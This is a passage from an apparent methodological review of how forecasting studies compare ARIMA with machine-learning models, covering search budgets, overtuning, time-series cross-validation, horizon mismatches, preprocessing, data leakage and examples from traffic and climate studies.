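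Adam's formula helps explain the change. It divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients plus ε, which is normally tiny. In their final search, Cooper and colleagues used values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². These values are far larger than the running measure, so Adam behaves almost like one of the simpler optimizers it was compared with. The original grid left out the settings that would have let Adam match those optimizers. Similarly, seasonal ARIMA can reproduce the seasonal naive forecast, but only if the grid includes D = 1.

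Significance tests don't solve this problem. The confidence intervals reflect random variation between training runs for a fixed grid, and Cooper and colleagues point out that these intervals seemed to support opposite conclusions under the two grids. Publishing the code and data doesn't help much either, because other researchers who use the same grid will get the same result. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), therefore recommends that researchers explain how they chose the grid.

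A winning value at the edge of its range is a warning sign, because a better one may lie outside. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the range of ε until Adam's accuracy began to fall. They also proposed a stricter form of random search, in which the researcher splits the trials into groups, draws a conclusion from each, and accepts it only if every group leads to the same one. They proved that this prevents contradictory conclusions, provided that the ranges a researcher might reasonably search don't differ too much.

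In practice they used a looser version, with 200 trials per optimizer and 10,000 random subsamples. About 79% of the subsamples contradicted the claim that the simplest optimizer beats Adam. That is enough to reject the claim if 75% agreement is required, but not if 80% is required, in which case no conclusion is drawn. Many differences in forecasting papers are so small that drawing no conclusion may often be right.

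### Scores at every budget

A results table usually shows only the winner of each search, although the researchers have the scores of all the losers too. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used those scores to estimate how well a method would have done with a smaller budget. If V is the validation accuracy of a randomly drawn configuration, the expected best accuracy after n draws is

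$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\Bigl(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\Bigr)$$

where P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the tried configurations that scored v or less. The best of n draws is at most v only if all n of them are, which is why the formula has an nth power. For forecast errors, where lower is better, the inequalities point the other way.

Suppose five configurations have validation errors of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. With a budget of one random draw, the expected error is the average, 10. With two draws, made with replacement, the chance that the lower error is 8 is 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36. The chances that it is 9, 10, 11 or 12 are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, so the expected lower error is 9.2. Repeating this for every budget produces a curve, and plotting the curves of two methods together shows whether the winner depends on the amount of search.

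Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this formula makes methods look slightly worse than they are, because it allows the same configuration to come up twice, which wastes a draw. Averaging over pairs of different configurations gives 9.0 in the example instead of 9.2, and the paper provides the general version. This bias can matter in a close comparison. In the paper's simulation of two document classifiers with 25 trials each, the original formula ranked the worse one higher at budgets of 20 to 25.

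Which of two methods scores higher often depends on how many configurations are tried. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a neural network on the task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network was better after that. After all 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. Researchers who tried five configurations of each method could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from researchers who tried fifty, without either group making a mistake.

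In forecasting, too, which of two methods ranks higher can change as the number of trials grows. Huang, Wu and Tseng (2026), in *TRACE-CASH*, gave seven search methods 200 trials each to choose and tune a neural forecaster on 41 tasks. They ranked the methods by the test error of the best configuration found so far, so a lower rank is better. Over the first 75 trials, TPE had an average rank of 3.69, against 4.15 for SMAC3. Over the remaining trials, SMAC3 was ahead, with an average rank of 3.44 against 3.91 for TPE. Both methods chose from the same forecasting models, so the reversal came from the search alone.

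A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative. Dodge and colleagues argue that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be responsible. By this argument, we would learn more if ARIMA with nine candidates beat support vector regression with 256 than if it lost.

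Giving both methods the same number of trials may still not be fair. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, on different hardware, so 50 logistic regression trials took as long as two neural network trials. Researchers have also already narrowed the search ranges for well-known methods, and a trial drawn from a good range is more likely to find good settings than one drawn from a poor range. In forecasting, this could favor either side. AutoARIMA starts from four models that its designers chose from experience, and the usual grid for support vector regression also comes from years of practice.

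The curves are also limited because they show validation scores. Like the second column of the table in the worked example, these scores include luck, so the method with the noisier scores will look better than it is.

### Overtuning

In practice, more search can raise the error on new data, although in the worked example it always lowers the expected error, by less and less. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed such a rise in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using kernel ridge regression, a close relative of support vector regression, as a classifier. They generated 1,000 small data sets of 64 examples each and adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but the average error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as further adjustments fitted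 quirks of the 64 examples.

They found the same problem on real data. On 13 benchmarks, they compared the usual Gaussian kernel, which has one width, with a more flexible version that has a separate width for each input. The flexible kernel includes the ordinary one as a special case, so its best settings can't be worse. Yet it was significantly better on only one benchmark and significantly worse on most. On data about heart disease, with 13 inputs, the flexible kernel had the better validation score but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, against 16.7% for the ordinary kernel. A larger search space therefore isn't necessarily an advantage. (MetaARIMA also became less accurate with a longer shortlist, though probably for a different reason.)

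Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens. During a search, the configuration with the best validation score so far is the current leader. They call it overtuning when the final leader has a higher error on new data than some earlier leader had. To compare different tasks, they divide the loss by the largest improvement that the search had made:

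$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{error of final leader} - \text{lowest error of any leader}}{\text{error of first configuration} - \text{lowest error of any leader}}$$

If the first configuration has an error of 10, a later leader has 9 and the final choice has 9.2, the relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning that the search lost a fifth of its gain. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration, so the researcher would have done better not to tune.

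Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of the searches had none, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the starting point. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches that never found a meaningful improvement on new data, though tuning may have worsened results in some of those too. The rate of overtuning varied a lot between studies, from almost zero in one to more than half of the searches in two others, where it was severe in over 15%.

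In a closer analysis of one study, overtuning became more common as searches went on, though the effect leveled off. It was also more common with small data sets, with flexible models such as boosted trees, and when researchers validated on a single held-out portion rather than with repeated cross-validation. Most of the data were tables of unrelated examples, so the rates may not apply to forecasting, but many forecasting comparisons have these risk factors. For example, the hepatitis study had 126 months of data before its test period, while the smallest data sets in the analysis had 500 examples.

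Overtuning can also shrink a gap between two methods. If researchers try hundreds of configurations of a flexible machine-learning model on one year of validation data, the one they select might forecast less accurately than the defaults, and ARIMA would then look better by comparison. An extensive search therefore doesn't prove that a method reached its normal accuracy.

### When cross-validation works for time series

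Researchers want less noisy validation scores when series are short. Machine learning's standard method is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples at random into k groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. This method seems unsuitable for time series because the model learns from values that came after the ones it predicts, and neighboring values tend to be similar.

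Even so, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that researchers can use ordinary k-fold cross-validation for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. In that case, the errors in March and May carry no information about the error in April, so training on those months doesn't give the model an unfair hint when it is tested on April. In simulations for the working-paper version, *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction* (2015), k-fold cross-validation did better than testing only on the end of the series.

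The result also applies to many machine-learning forecasters, such as support vector regression with lagged inputs, because they predict from lagged values too, as R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) explains. But the condition about errors can easily fail, for example when a model of a seasonal series uses only the last three months. The R function for this kind of cross-validation therefore includes a Ljung-Box test, which checks the residuals for correlation (Caceres and Hyndman, *CVar {forecast}*).

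Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes that uncorrelated errors are enough, showing that cross-validation is still biased in general even if the errors can't be predicted from the past. One possible reason is that the value held out for April is also an input to the training example for May, so it still influences the fitted model.

*How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023) argues that the bias in cross-validation is often negligible, and that a method with more bias but less noise can be the better choice. Cawley and Talbot make a similar point about tuning. If the bias shifts every configuration's score equally, the same one still ranks first. Noise is more harmful because it changes the ranking.

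Several common situations call for rolling-origin validation instead. The theory of Bergmeir and colleagues doesn't cover ARIMA models with moving-average terms, which need the errors in sequence. It also doesn't help if the series is changing, because a random mix of old and new months is then a misleading guide to how the model will do next year. A researcher who wants forecasts twelve months ahead also needs to validate at that horizon. Rolling-origin validation handles all three cases because it imitates the way people use forecasts. Its drawbacks are that it requires more fitting and bases the early forecasts on less data.

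### Nested validation

Neither form of validation gives an unbiased error estimate for the winner if the same scores were used to choose it. Cawley and Talbot tested a common shortcut, in which researchers tune a method once on all of the data and then run cross-validation with those settings. On all 13 benchmarks, the shortcut gave a lower error than tuning again inside each fold. On breast cancer data, the error was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% without it. That difference was larger than the one between three algorithms in a separate comparison on the same data, where they tuned every method properly and the errors were all between 26.5% and 26.7%.

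A flawed tuning procedure can bias a comparison even when it is applied to both methods. Cawley and Talbot also examined a popular procedure that tunes on the first five of many data splits and uses the median settings for all of them. On five of the 13 benchmarks, it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival method. It also helped methods with unreliable tuning the most, because the median hid that unreliability.

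Nested validation avoids this by repeating the whole search for each test period, using only the data from before that period. With ten years of monthly data, a researcher could tune on years one to seven and forecast year eight, then tune on years one to eight and forecast year nine, and so on. Each search needs its own validation data from the earlier years. With 320 configurations and three test years, nested validation requires at least 960 fits, which is practical for ARIMA or support vector regression on one series but takes a lot of computation for large neural networks.

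A single split into training, validation and test data also keeps the luck in the winning validation score out of the reported error. Nested validation adds test periods, so the result depends less on whether one year happened to suit one method. It also measures the complete procedure, including how often the search picks a bad configuration. But it doesn't make the search budgets equal. In the worked example, nested validation would give errors of about 9.07 and 9.51, and the method with 320 tries would still win.

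### A gap that appeared after grid search

A study of business processes shows how these problems can combine. In *Actor-Enriched Time Series Forecasting of Process Performance*, Leribaux, Oyamada and colleagues (2025) tested whether data on how staff handle work, such as how often they interrupt a task or hand it over, helps to forecast how long cases starting the next day will take to complete. They compared boosted trees and neural networks with and without this data, using two sets of records from financial services and one from a hospital.

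With default settings, the added features often gave no advantage, but after grid search they reduced the error in nearly every comparison. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, the typical error (RMSE) fell from 12.5 to 9.6 hours on the 2012 financial records and from 10.1 to 9.2 hours on the 2017 ones. Leribaux and colleagues conclude that tuning was essential for revealing the features' value.

Extra inputs can require different settings, but the study didn't tune the versions with and without the added features separately. It searched a shared grid and kept configurations under which the version with the added features consistently did better. This procedure would tend to show an advantage for that version even if the features were of little use. The grids contained 324 combinations for the trees and 512 for the neural networks, and with useless features, chance alone would put the larger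 version ahead in about half of them.

It is unclear whether the settings were judged on the validation data or the test data. If the test data were used, the reported gap is partly due to luck. If only the validation data were used, the settings may still have suited one version and put the other at a disadvantage. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may have limited the baselines' accuracy and suggests separate tuning for future work. The uncertainty is also large, and the confidence intervals for XGBoost on both sets of financial records overlap.

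The grid may also have left out better values for XGBoost, since the winning settings on both sets of financial records were the fewest trees and the smallest tree depth available. The one clear exception to the general improvement is a neural network whose error on the hospital records rose from 18.0 to 22.4 days. But the table gives the same result, to three decimals, for a different network with four times as many hidden units, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

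The ARIMA benchmark received no comparable search. Leribaux and colleagues fitted it to the day-to-day changes in completion time and describe it as reflecting a random walk. They don't report its orders, any seasonal terms or how they selected it, and they don't include it in their list of tuned models. Its error was 14.5 hours on the 2017 financial records and 48.3 days on the hospital records, where the best model's error was 18.0 days. On the 2012 records, ARIMA had an error of 15.9 hours, compared with 17.5 to 17.8 hours for the four neural networks without the added features, even after the shared grid search.

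## Do both sides get the same data and make the same forecast?

A comparison is unfair if one method receives data the other lacks, or if the two forecast different distances ahead, even when both are tuned equally thoroughly. No choice of ARIMA orders can make up for these differences, and some of them change the error more than any tuning does.

### One step ahead or many

Suppose a series is a random walk whose steps have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The best forecast for any later date is the latest known value. One step ahead, the error is a single random step, so the mean squared error is 1. Two steps ahead, the error is the sum of two independent steps, with a mean squared error of 2, and twelve steps ahead it is 12. A researcher who forecasts a whole year of months from one date therefore has an average squared error of

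$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 12}{12} = 6.5$$

A researcher who learns each month's true value before forecasting the next has an average squared error of 1. Both researchers use the same forecasting rule, but if a results table lists the other researcher's error under ARIMA and this one's under a neural network, the network seems to have cut the squared error by 85%.

The distortion is smaller for series that return to a stable level. For an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5 and an error variance of 1, the expected squared error h steps ahead is 1 + φ² + … + φ^(2h−2), which levels off at 1.33. Its average over twelve steps is 1.30, so the mismatch raises the error by only 30%. The danger is greatest for series close to a random walk. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives stock prices, wind power and wind speed as examples. It also warns against judging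 such forecasts from a plot. One-step forecasts of a random walk look excellent because the line follows the true values one step late.

A researcher can easily create this mismatch by accident. In R, fitting an ARIMA model and asking for 60 months gives 60 forecasts, all made from the last training date. For a machine-learning model, the researcher divides the test period into examples whose inputs are past values from the test data, so every forecast is one step ahead. One-step test forecasts are much more common among people trained in machine learning than among those trained in statistics, according to the Hyndsight blog post *Out-of-sample one-step forecasts* (2013).

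Researchers can give both models the same forecasting task by changing how either one is run. *One-step forecasts on test data*, a textbook section, shows how to apply a fitted ARIMA model to the test data with one more line of R, without re-estimating the coefficients. A machine-learning model can use its own forecasts as inputs for later steps, or produce all twelve values at once. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes both strategies. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) matched the two models by running both ARIMA and a neural network with and without rolling forecasts in *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM for prediction of hemorrhagic fever*.

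Even when both sides forecast the same horizon, the choice of horizon can decide which one is more accurate. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in an Ontario COVID-19 series, ARIMA adjusted quickly when new data changed direction, but its error grew more sharply with the horizon than those of two tree-based methods. This is only one series, but it is a good reason not to judge year-ahead forecasts by a one-month test.

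### Outside variables

Bayesian networks and machine-learning models often receive variables such as temperature or holidays, while an ordinary ARIMA model uses only the past values of the series. If a network with temperature data forecasts better than ARIMA, the improvement may come from the temperature data rather than the type of model.

The matched baseline is a regression with ARIMA errors, also called dynamic regression. The lecture slides *Dynamic regression* write it as

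$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_k x_{k,t} + \eta_t$$

where the x terms are the outside variables and η_t, the part they don't explain, follows an ARIMA model. Suppose the shop runs an advertising campaign in some quarters, and the coefficient on the campaign is 3. The model then adds 3 to its forecast for any quarter with a campaign, and forecasts the rest of the sales from their own past.

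The software should estimate the regression and the ARIMA model for its errors, η_t, together. Ordinary regression ignores the correlation in η_t, which makes the coefficients less precise and usually makes their p-values too small. R's auto.arima accepts outside variables and chooses the orders for η_t, so the matched baseline takes little extra work. Many people are still confused about how these variables enter ARIMA models, which *The ARIMAX model muddle* (Research tips, 2010) blames partly on textbooks and help files. The regression is linear in the variables supplied, so if a network still forecasts better with the same inputs, a non-linear effect is a more plausible explanation.

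Both sides should also use only information that would have been available when the forecast was made. Holiday dates are known years ahead, but next month's temperature isn't, so a study that supplies the measured temperature for the month being forecast tests something nobody could do in practice. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this feature leakage and notes that it confuses a model's ability with its access to information. A smaller version of the mistake is to build a "day-ahead" model that needs summaries of the whole current day and so can't be run before midnight.

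In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such difference in inputs. The original code of one neural forecaster, iTransformer, uses calendar variables, while that of another, PatchTST, doesn't. The researchers ran neural forecasters on the electricity use of 321 customers, 21 weather variables, traffic at 862 road sensors and the output of 137 solar plants. Each model forecast 96 steps ahead, and the results are averages of three runs.

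On the solar data, iTransformer with calendar variables had a mean squared error of 0.197, 12% lower than the 0.225 for PatchTST without them. When both models had the calendar variables, the errors were 0.197 for iTransformer and 0.196 for PatchTST, and when neither had them, the errors were 0.221 and 0.225. Almost the whole gap therefore came from the inputs. The effect of adding calendar variables varied across models and datasets, from a 14% reduction in error to a slight increase.

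A good design tests each method with and without the extra variables. *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM in Forecasting the Incidence of HFMD* did this with weather variables, using ARIMA and a neural network to forecast hand, foot and mouth disease in the Chinese city of Ningbo.

### Refitting

With a rolling origin, the simplest way to use each new value is to add it to the model's inputs and leave the coefficients unchanged. The researcher can also re-estimate the coefficients, or even repeat the search for orders. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, researchers usually refit ARIMA at every new date but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally.

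This can favor ARIMA if the series changes during the test. The earlier AR(1) model for the shop has a constant of 7.5 and φ = 0.5, so its long-run level is 15. If sales settle at a new level of 20, the old coefficients give a forecast of 7.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 17.5 every quarter, which is 2.5 too low, until someone refits the model. A random walk adapts after one quarter without refitting.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that global models often kept their accuracy over a wide range of retraining schedules, whereas local models were more sensitive to the schedule. Retraining periodically instead of continuously can also reduce computing costs by up to 75%. A ban on refitting might therefore handicap ARIMA, a local model that takes little computation to refit on a single series, even if the ban applied to both sides. It seems fairer to retrain each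 method as often as its users would, and to report the schedule.

The amount of training history can also affect accuracy. In the Ontario study, adding older data sometimes made the forecasts worse because testing and transmission had changed. If one method trains on a recent window and the other on the whole record, the difference in their accuracy partly reflects the choice of training data.

### Differencing, scaling and logs

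An ARIMA model does its own preprocessing by differencing the series as specified by d and D, but support vector regression has no such step. If sales have grown far beyond anything in the training data, the Gaussian kernel's similarities to past stretches are all close to zero, and the forecast falls back to the constant b. Differencing the series first would largely prevent this. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that credit ARIMA with a special ability to handle changing levels, because researchers can also difference the data for any machine-learning method.

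Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 forecasters on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition, most of them quarterly. They ran every forecaster on 16 versions of the data, one for each combination of four optional steps: a Box-Cox transformation (a family that includes the logarithm), seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing, and scaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They chose the ARIMA orders automatically but left the machine-learning settings fixed, with short input windows. In the main experiment, they trained the machine-learning models on many series at once.

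The table shows the average MASE for some of the forecasters. The MLP is a basic neural network, and Informer and PatchTST are transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

| Forecaster | No preprocessing | Scaling | Differencing and scaling | Best version for each series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.38 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.60 | 1.41 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
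| XGBoost | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 | 1.14 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 | 1.31 |

Many benchmarks only scale the data. With scaling alone, ARIMA's error was 38% lower than XGBoost's and 53% lower than the MLP's. When the data were also differenced, XGBoost was 2% better than ARIMA, and the MLP was about level with ARIMA. In this case, the usual benchmark was unfair to the machine-learning models. The ranking after differencing also depends on the error measure, since ARIMA stayed slightly ahead of XGBoost on a percentage measure, at 9.60 against 9.76.

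Giving every method the same preprocessing doesn't solve the problem, because differencing made Theta and PatchTST worse, and both already have ways of dealing with a changing level. Too many steps can also produce very large errors. With a Box-Cox transformation and both types of differencing, linear regression had an average MASE above 10³⁷ because reversing the transformation magnified some bad forecasts.

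Galindo Padilha and colleagues chose the best version for each series after seeing the test errors, so their headline improvement, which averages 27% to 87% depending on the forecaster, is partly luck. If all 16 versions were equally good for a series, and their errors varied independently and normally around the mean with a standard deviation of 20%, the lowest error would still be about 35% below the mean. Forecasters with erratic results gain the most from choosing this way. The column for differencing and scaling is better evidence because it applies one rule to all the series.

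Taking logarithms can also change what the model forecasts. If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, converting a forecast back gives the median of the possible outcomes, not their mean. Suppose five equally likely outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Forecasting the median, 1, gives a mean absolute error of 1, while forecasting the mean, 2, gives 1.6. The mean has the lower mean squared error, 4 compared with 5. ARIMA software normally forecasts the mean, so a rival trained to minimize absolute error has an advantage when the study reports absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers in which only the proposed method was trained to optimize the measure used to score all the methods.

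A researcher who removes the seasonal pattern before training a network should also try ARIMA on the seasonally adjusted series, especially if the original ARIMA baseline had no seasonal terms.

### Learning from many series

For a retailer with a thousand shops, a global model's larger supply of data is an advantage. The model can forecast for a new shop with almost no history, which ordinary ARIMA can't do. The extra data becomes a confounder when a study credits the resulting gain in accuracy to something else, such as a new network design or the ability to fit curves. The advantage also doesn't help someone with only one series and no related data.

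Galindo Padilha and colleagues also trained the machine-learning models on each series separately, which shows the effect of pooling. With differencing and scaling, XGBoost had a MASE of 2.73 on separate series and 2.16 on pooled ones. ARIMA's was 2.20, so XGBoost beat ARIMA only when trained on pooled series. Pooling hardly changed linear regression's MASE, which went from 2.28 to 2.27. It made PatchTST without preprocessing worse, raising its MASE from 2.27 to 2.77.

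Moretti and colleagues tested linear autoregression, a close relative of ARIMA, rather than ARIMA itself. They fitted it both to each series separately and to all the series together. Fitting the series separately gave a squared error 17% lower on the weather data and 4% lower on electricity, while fitting them together gave one 4% lower on traffic. The two were about equal on solar power. The weather and traffic results make sense because the weather series measure different physical quantities, while the traffic sensors all measure the same thing. On the weather data, the separately fitted linear model had the lowest squared error of the ten models compared, though not the lowest absolute error.

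Some neural forecasters fall between local and global, sharing most of their parameters but keeping a few for each series. Authors don't always mention this, and Moretti and colleagues sometimes had to read the code to find out. These per-series parameters can reverse a ranking. On the electricity data, TimeMixer with them had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.154 for iTransformer without them. But iTransformer was 8% better when both models had such parameters and 14% better when neither did.

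Moretti and colleagues therefore want researchers to change one design choice at a time and publish a list of the others. They consider the objection that fair tests of whole systems are enough for progress, as in the M forecasting competitions, which helped to show the value of global models. That seems right for someone who only wants the most accurate forecasts, but such tests don't help with claims about causes, such as the hepatitis study's conclusion that non-linear models outperform linear ones. When a global neural network beats ARIMA, researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from pooling by also testing a pooled linear autoregression and a version of the network trained on single series.

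### Future data in the inputs

Leakage means that a model has used data from after the date of its forecast. Smoothing a series before splitting it into training and test data is an easy way to cause it. Suppose a researcher replaces each quarter of the shop's sales by the average of that quarter and its two neighbors. For the last quarter of year two, the average is (19 + 14 + 13) / 3 = 15.33, where 13 is the first value of year three. A model that receives this average along with the last two true values can work out the next quarter exactly:

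$$3 \times 15.33 - 19 - 14 = 13$$

This would work even if sales were completely random. An ARIMA model fitted to the original sales lacks that information and would look far worse.

Decomposition causes the same problem less obviously. Many hybrid forecasters break a series into smoother components, forecast each one with a neural network, and add up the results. Wavelets and other common techniques compute a component's value at each date from data before and after that date. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a proof of this for one wavelet method. Even so, *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works as examples of researchers decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets. If the ARIMA baselines in those works used the original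 series, only the hybrids had information about the future.

The remedy is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast date, using only the data available by then. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) calls this walk-forward decomposition. *VMDNet* (2025) uses a narrower version that decomposes each input window separately. Both methods take more computing, and the latest components may change whenever a new value arrives, so they are harder to forecast than components computed using later data.

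Scaling usually leaks much less. The shop's sales range from 10 to 19 in the first two years and from 10 to 22 over all three. If a researcher rescales all three years to a range of 0 to 1, the 19 becomes 0.75, and a forecaster could infer from this that a higher value is coming. Rescaling doesn't affect ARIMA's forecasts once they are converted back, so any benefit goes to the other method. Scaling with the minimum and maximum of the training data avoids the leak.

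Researchers can test for all these mistakes by replacing every value after the forecast date with arbitrary numbers and rerunning the whole procedure with the same random seed. If the forecast changes, future data has leaked into it.

Global models can also learn about the future from other series. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the M3 and M4 competition series cover different dates, so one series' training data may include a recession that falls in another's test period. Pretrained forecasters may have been trained on the test series themselves. The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) relies on developers to report such overlaps because detecting them automatically is still an unsolved problem. Keeping the test data secret, or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, would prevent models from training on the test data, but both make it harder to develop models. Galindo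 Padilha and colleagues avoided the risk by using a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series.

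## How did studies of support vector regression and Bayesian networks set up their ARIMA baselines?

Some researchers who compare ARIMA with support vector regression use a carefully fitted seasonal model as the baseline, while others use a fixed AR(1). The effort they put into the machine-learning models varies just as much. In a study of road traffic, one version of a seasonal ARIMA model performed better than support vector regression and another version of the same model performed worse.

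### Road traffic

Lippi, Bertini and Frasconi (2013), in *Short-Term Traffic Flow Forecasting*, forecast traffic flow 15 minutes ahead at 16 freeway measuring stations in the Los Angeles area. Their data were 15-minute vehicle counts for working days from January to September 2009, with May and June used for validation and July to September for testing. Most earlier papers on support vector regression for traffic did not compare it with ARIMA. Of the three that Lippi and colleagues discuss, one compared the method with simple forecasts such as a historical average, one compared it only with neural networks, and one tested it on a few days of data without any classical time-series model.

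Lippi and colleagues used three versions of ARIMA. For a non-seasonal model, they used R's auto.arima to choose the orders. For a seasonal model, they took the orders (1,0,1)(0,1,1) from earlier traffic research and didn't look for better ones. They fitted the seasonal model in two ways. The first was to estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood and then forecast with a simple formula. The second was to use a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates of unobserved quantities whenever a new value arrives.

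They tried a wider range of settings for support vector regression. Using five of the stations, they tuned C and γ on the validation months and tried lookback windows of 45, 90 and 180 minutes. They also tested adding the historical average for that time of day as an input, which helped. They then compared one model with a weekly pattern, one with a daily pattern, and a separate model for each weekday.

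They proposed a version of support vector regression for seasonal data. It multiplies the Gaussian kernel by a second similarity, exp(−γ_S d²), where d is the distance between two times of day. If d counts quarter-hours and γ_S is 0.1, an example from half an hour earlier in the day keeps 67% of its similarity, and one from two hours earlier keeps 0.2%. The forecast then depends mostly on what happened at about the same time on other days, much as in a seasonal ARIMA model.

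Seasonal ARIMA with the Kalman filter had the lowest average error, and the new seasonal support vector regression came second. Ordinary support vector regression did worse than both, but it beat the neural network and the seasonal ARIMA model fitted by maximum likelihood. If Lippi and colleagues had used only maximum likelihood, they would have reported that support vector regression beats seasonal ARIMA. Checking the model orders would not have revealed the problem, because both ARIMA versions used the same ones.

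It isn't clear what gave the Kalman version its advantage. In the paper's equations, the filter updates the coefficients with every new observation, which amounts to refitting the model every 15 minutes. The researchers seem to have trained support vector regression only once. But the algorithms they cite for their implementation normally estimate fixed coefficients, so the Kalman version may not have been refitted this way in practice. It also used a separate model for each weekday, while the other version used a single model with a weekly period, but the researchers found that the two approaches gave comparable results.

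The better baseline took a lot of work. The seasonal period was a working week, or 5 × 96 = 480 quarter-hours, and the standard algorithm stores roughly r⁴/8 numbers, where r is one more than the seasonal period. Those 6.7 billion or so numbers would take up about 54 gigabytes at eight bytes each, but the researchers' computer had only 16. They rewrote part of the R procedure to use less memory and split the data by weekday. Even then, training took more than twice as long as it did for the seasonal version of support vector regression. Someone who only needed a baseline for a new method might well have settled for maximum likelihood.

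A difference in the amount of tuning can't explain ARIMA's win, because support vector regression had the larger search and still lost. Lippi and colleagues also had no obvious reason to favor ARIMA, since their own method came second. But the borrowed ARIMA orders reflect earlier work on traffic data, so they represent more search than a single arbitrary try.

Other details of the set-up may have had small effects. The researchers scored forecasts by absolute percentage error and left out periods with fewer than 100 vehicles an hour. This measure suits support vector regression, whose loss is close to absolute error, better than a model fitted by squared error. But support vector regression also took historical averages from the training months as inputs, and these became outdated. At one station, the error from using the historical average as the forecast rose from 8.7% one month ahead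 to 11.1% five months ahead. The ranking also varied with the time of day, and between 7 and 8 in the morning support vector regression was more accurate than the Kalman version at some stations.

### Temperature, rainfall and rivers

The hydrologists Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2018) used less search on the machine-learning side of their comparisons in *Univariate time series forecasting of temperature and precipitation*. Their data were 17 temperature series and 33 rainfall series from Greece, each with 120 to 1,500 monthly values. They estimated the seasonal pattern from the training data, removed it before fitting the models, and restored it in the forecasts. They forecast only the last month of each series in one test, and the last 12 months from a single date in another.

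The ARIMA models were a fixed AR(1) and an automatic ARFIMA, whose orders the software chose with the help of AICc. ARFIMA extends ARIMA by allowing the differencing order d to be a fraction, which lets the influence of old values fade very slowly. The support vector regression models all used C = 1 and ε = 0.1, and were tried with every number of lags from 1 to 21.

The table shows the median errors, in degrees Celsius for temperature and millimeters for rainfall. For the two machine-learning methods, the median covers all the settings tried as well as all the series, so it describes a typical setting rather than one that a search would have chosen.

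| Forecaster | Temperature, next month | Temperature, 12 months (RMSE) | Rainfall, next month | Rainfall, 12 months (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.60 | 72 | 52 |
| AR(1) | 0.66 | 1.32 | 52 | 46 |
| Automatic ARFIMA | 0.88 | 1.28 | 45 | 45 |
| Theta | 1.00 | 1.14 | 40 | 41 |
| Neural network | 0.98 | 1.70 | 51 | 47 |
| Support vector regression | 0.90 | 1.31 | 39 | 41 |

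Over 12 months, support vector regression was about as accurate as the ARIMA models on temperature and somewhat more accurate on rainfall. The Theta method did about as well as support vector regression on rainfall, and its 12-month error on temperature was 13% lower. An advantage over ARIMA therefore doesn't mean that machine learning was necessary.

AR(1) did better than the seasonal naive forecast in all four columns, although it had done worse throughout the MetaARIMA experiments. This is probably because the data here had no seasonal pattern, so AR(1)'s lack of seasonal terms mattered less.

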